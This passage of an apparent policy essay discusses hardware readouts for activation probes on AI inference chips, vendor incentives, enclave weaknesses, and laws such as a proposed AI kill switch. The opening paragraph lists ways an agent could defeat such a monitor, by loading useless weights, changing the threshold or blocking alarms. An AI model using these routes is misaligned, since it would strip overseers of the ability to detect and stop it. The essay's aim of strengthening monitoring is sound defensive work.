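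The agent could still defeat the circuit by loading useless weights, changing the threshold or stopping the host from forwarding alarms. A hardware readout resists these attacks only if the chip checks the signature on the weights and sends the score to a separate computer that the agent can't control. An operator could get some of the same protection now by moving the monitor's settings and alarms to such a computer and using attestation to detect a missing probe. This would be cheaper than a new chip and easier to correct, but it depends on enclaves, which have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave and related security technologies.

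A fixed-function chip may have no place to add a software probe. Monitoring would then require either a readout built into the design or slower methods outside the chip, so a small readout circuit would be much more valuable on an HC1 than on a TPU.

### Why a vendor would include a readout

Customers buy inference chips for speed and efficiency, so a vendor has little commercial reason to add a safety feature. For example, ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI plans to improve performance per watt with its second-generation chip and to provide economical low-latency service with its third.

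Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for safety features in silicon at a conference in September 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*). According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he wanted measurements that could reveal abnormal behaviour, and "good observability as a hardware feature, not just as a debug tool". He seems to have meant monitoring of the hardware in general, since the article doesn't mention activations. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Jalapeño chip nine months later, it described the chip's efficiency, design and schedule but mentioned no safety readout or kill switch. OpenAI can still add probes to the programs that run on the chip.

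A readout could also have uses besides safety. Speculative decoding already gives vendors a reason to expose some hidden states. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI substantially improved the tracing in Jalapeño's second version. Tracing records what happens inside a chip so that engineers can tune its performance. A designer might be able to use some of the same wiring for a probe, but nothing published indicates that OpenAI's traces include activations.

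Mickens and colleagues want regulators to require hardware like Guillotine for the riskiest models. They also suggest reducing the legal liability of companies that use it, which would give buyers a reason to ask for it. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% for a monitoring system ordinarily, and 5% if regulations required it. If the illustrative readout is roughly realistic, its running costs would be far below either figure, and the vendor's engineering time would be the main expense.

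It isn't clear whether any law, standard or purchase contract in force by late 2026 requires a chip to expose activations or probe scores. These proposals cite legal duties that concern other things. Mickens and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, under which the European Commission can request technical documentation and source code for models that pose systemic risk. An inspector could use the source code to check whether a company runs a probe, but the duty they describe doesn't require the chip to support one. O'Gara and colleagues mention a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold measures computation, which is the kind of information least useful to a probe.

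US Congress members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in 2026, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. A kill switch can stop a model without revealing anything about its internal state, so a law requiring one wouldn't necessarily give anyone access to activations.

Private contracts are harder to check because chip makers and their largest customers rarely publish the terms. A buyer placing a large enough order could ask for signed, loadable probe weights and a score for every token without waiting for a law. Google and OpenAI, which design their own chips, could add these features to their next specifications.
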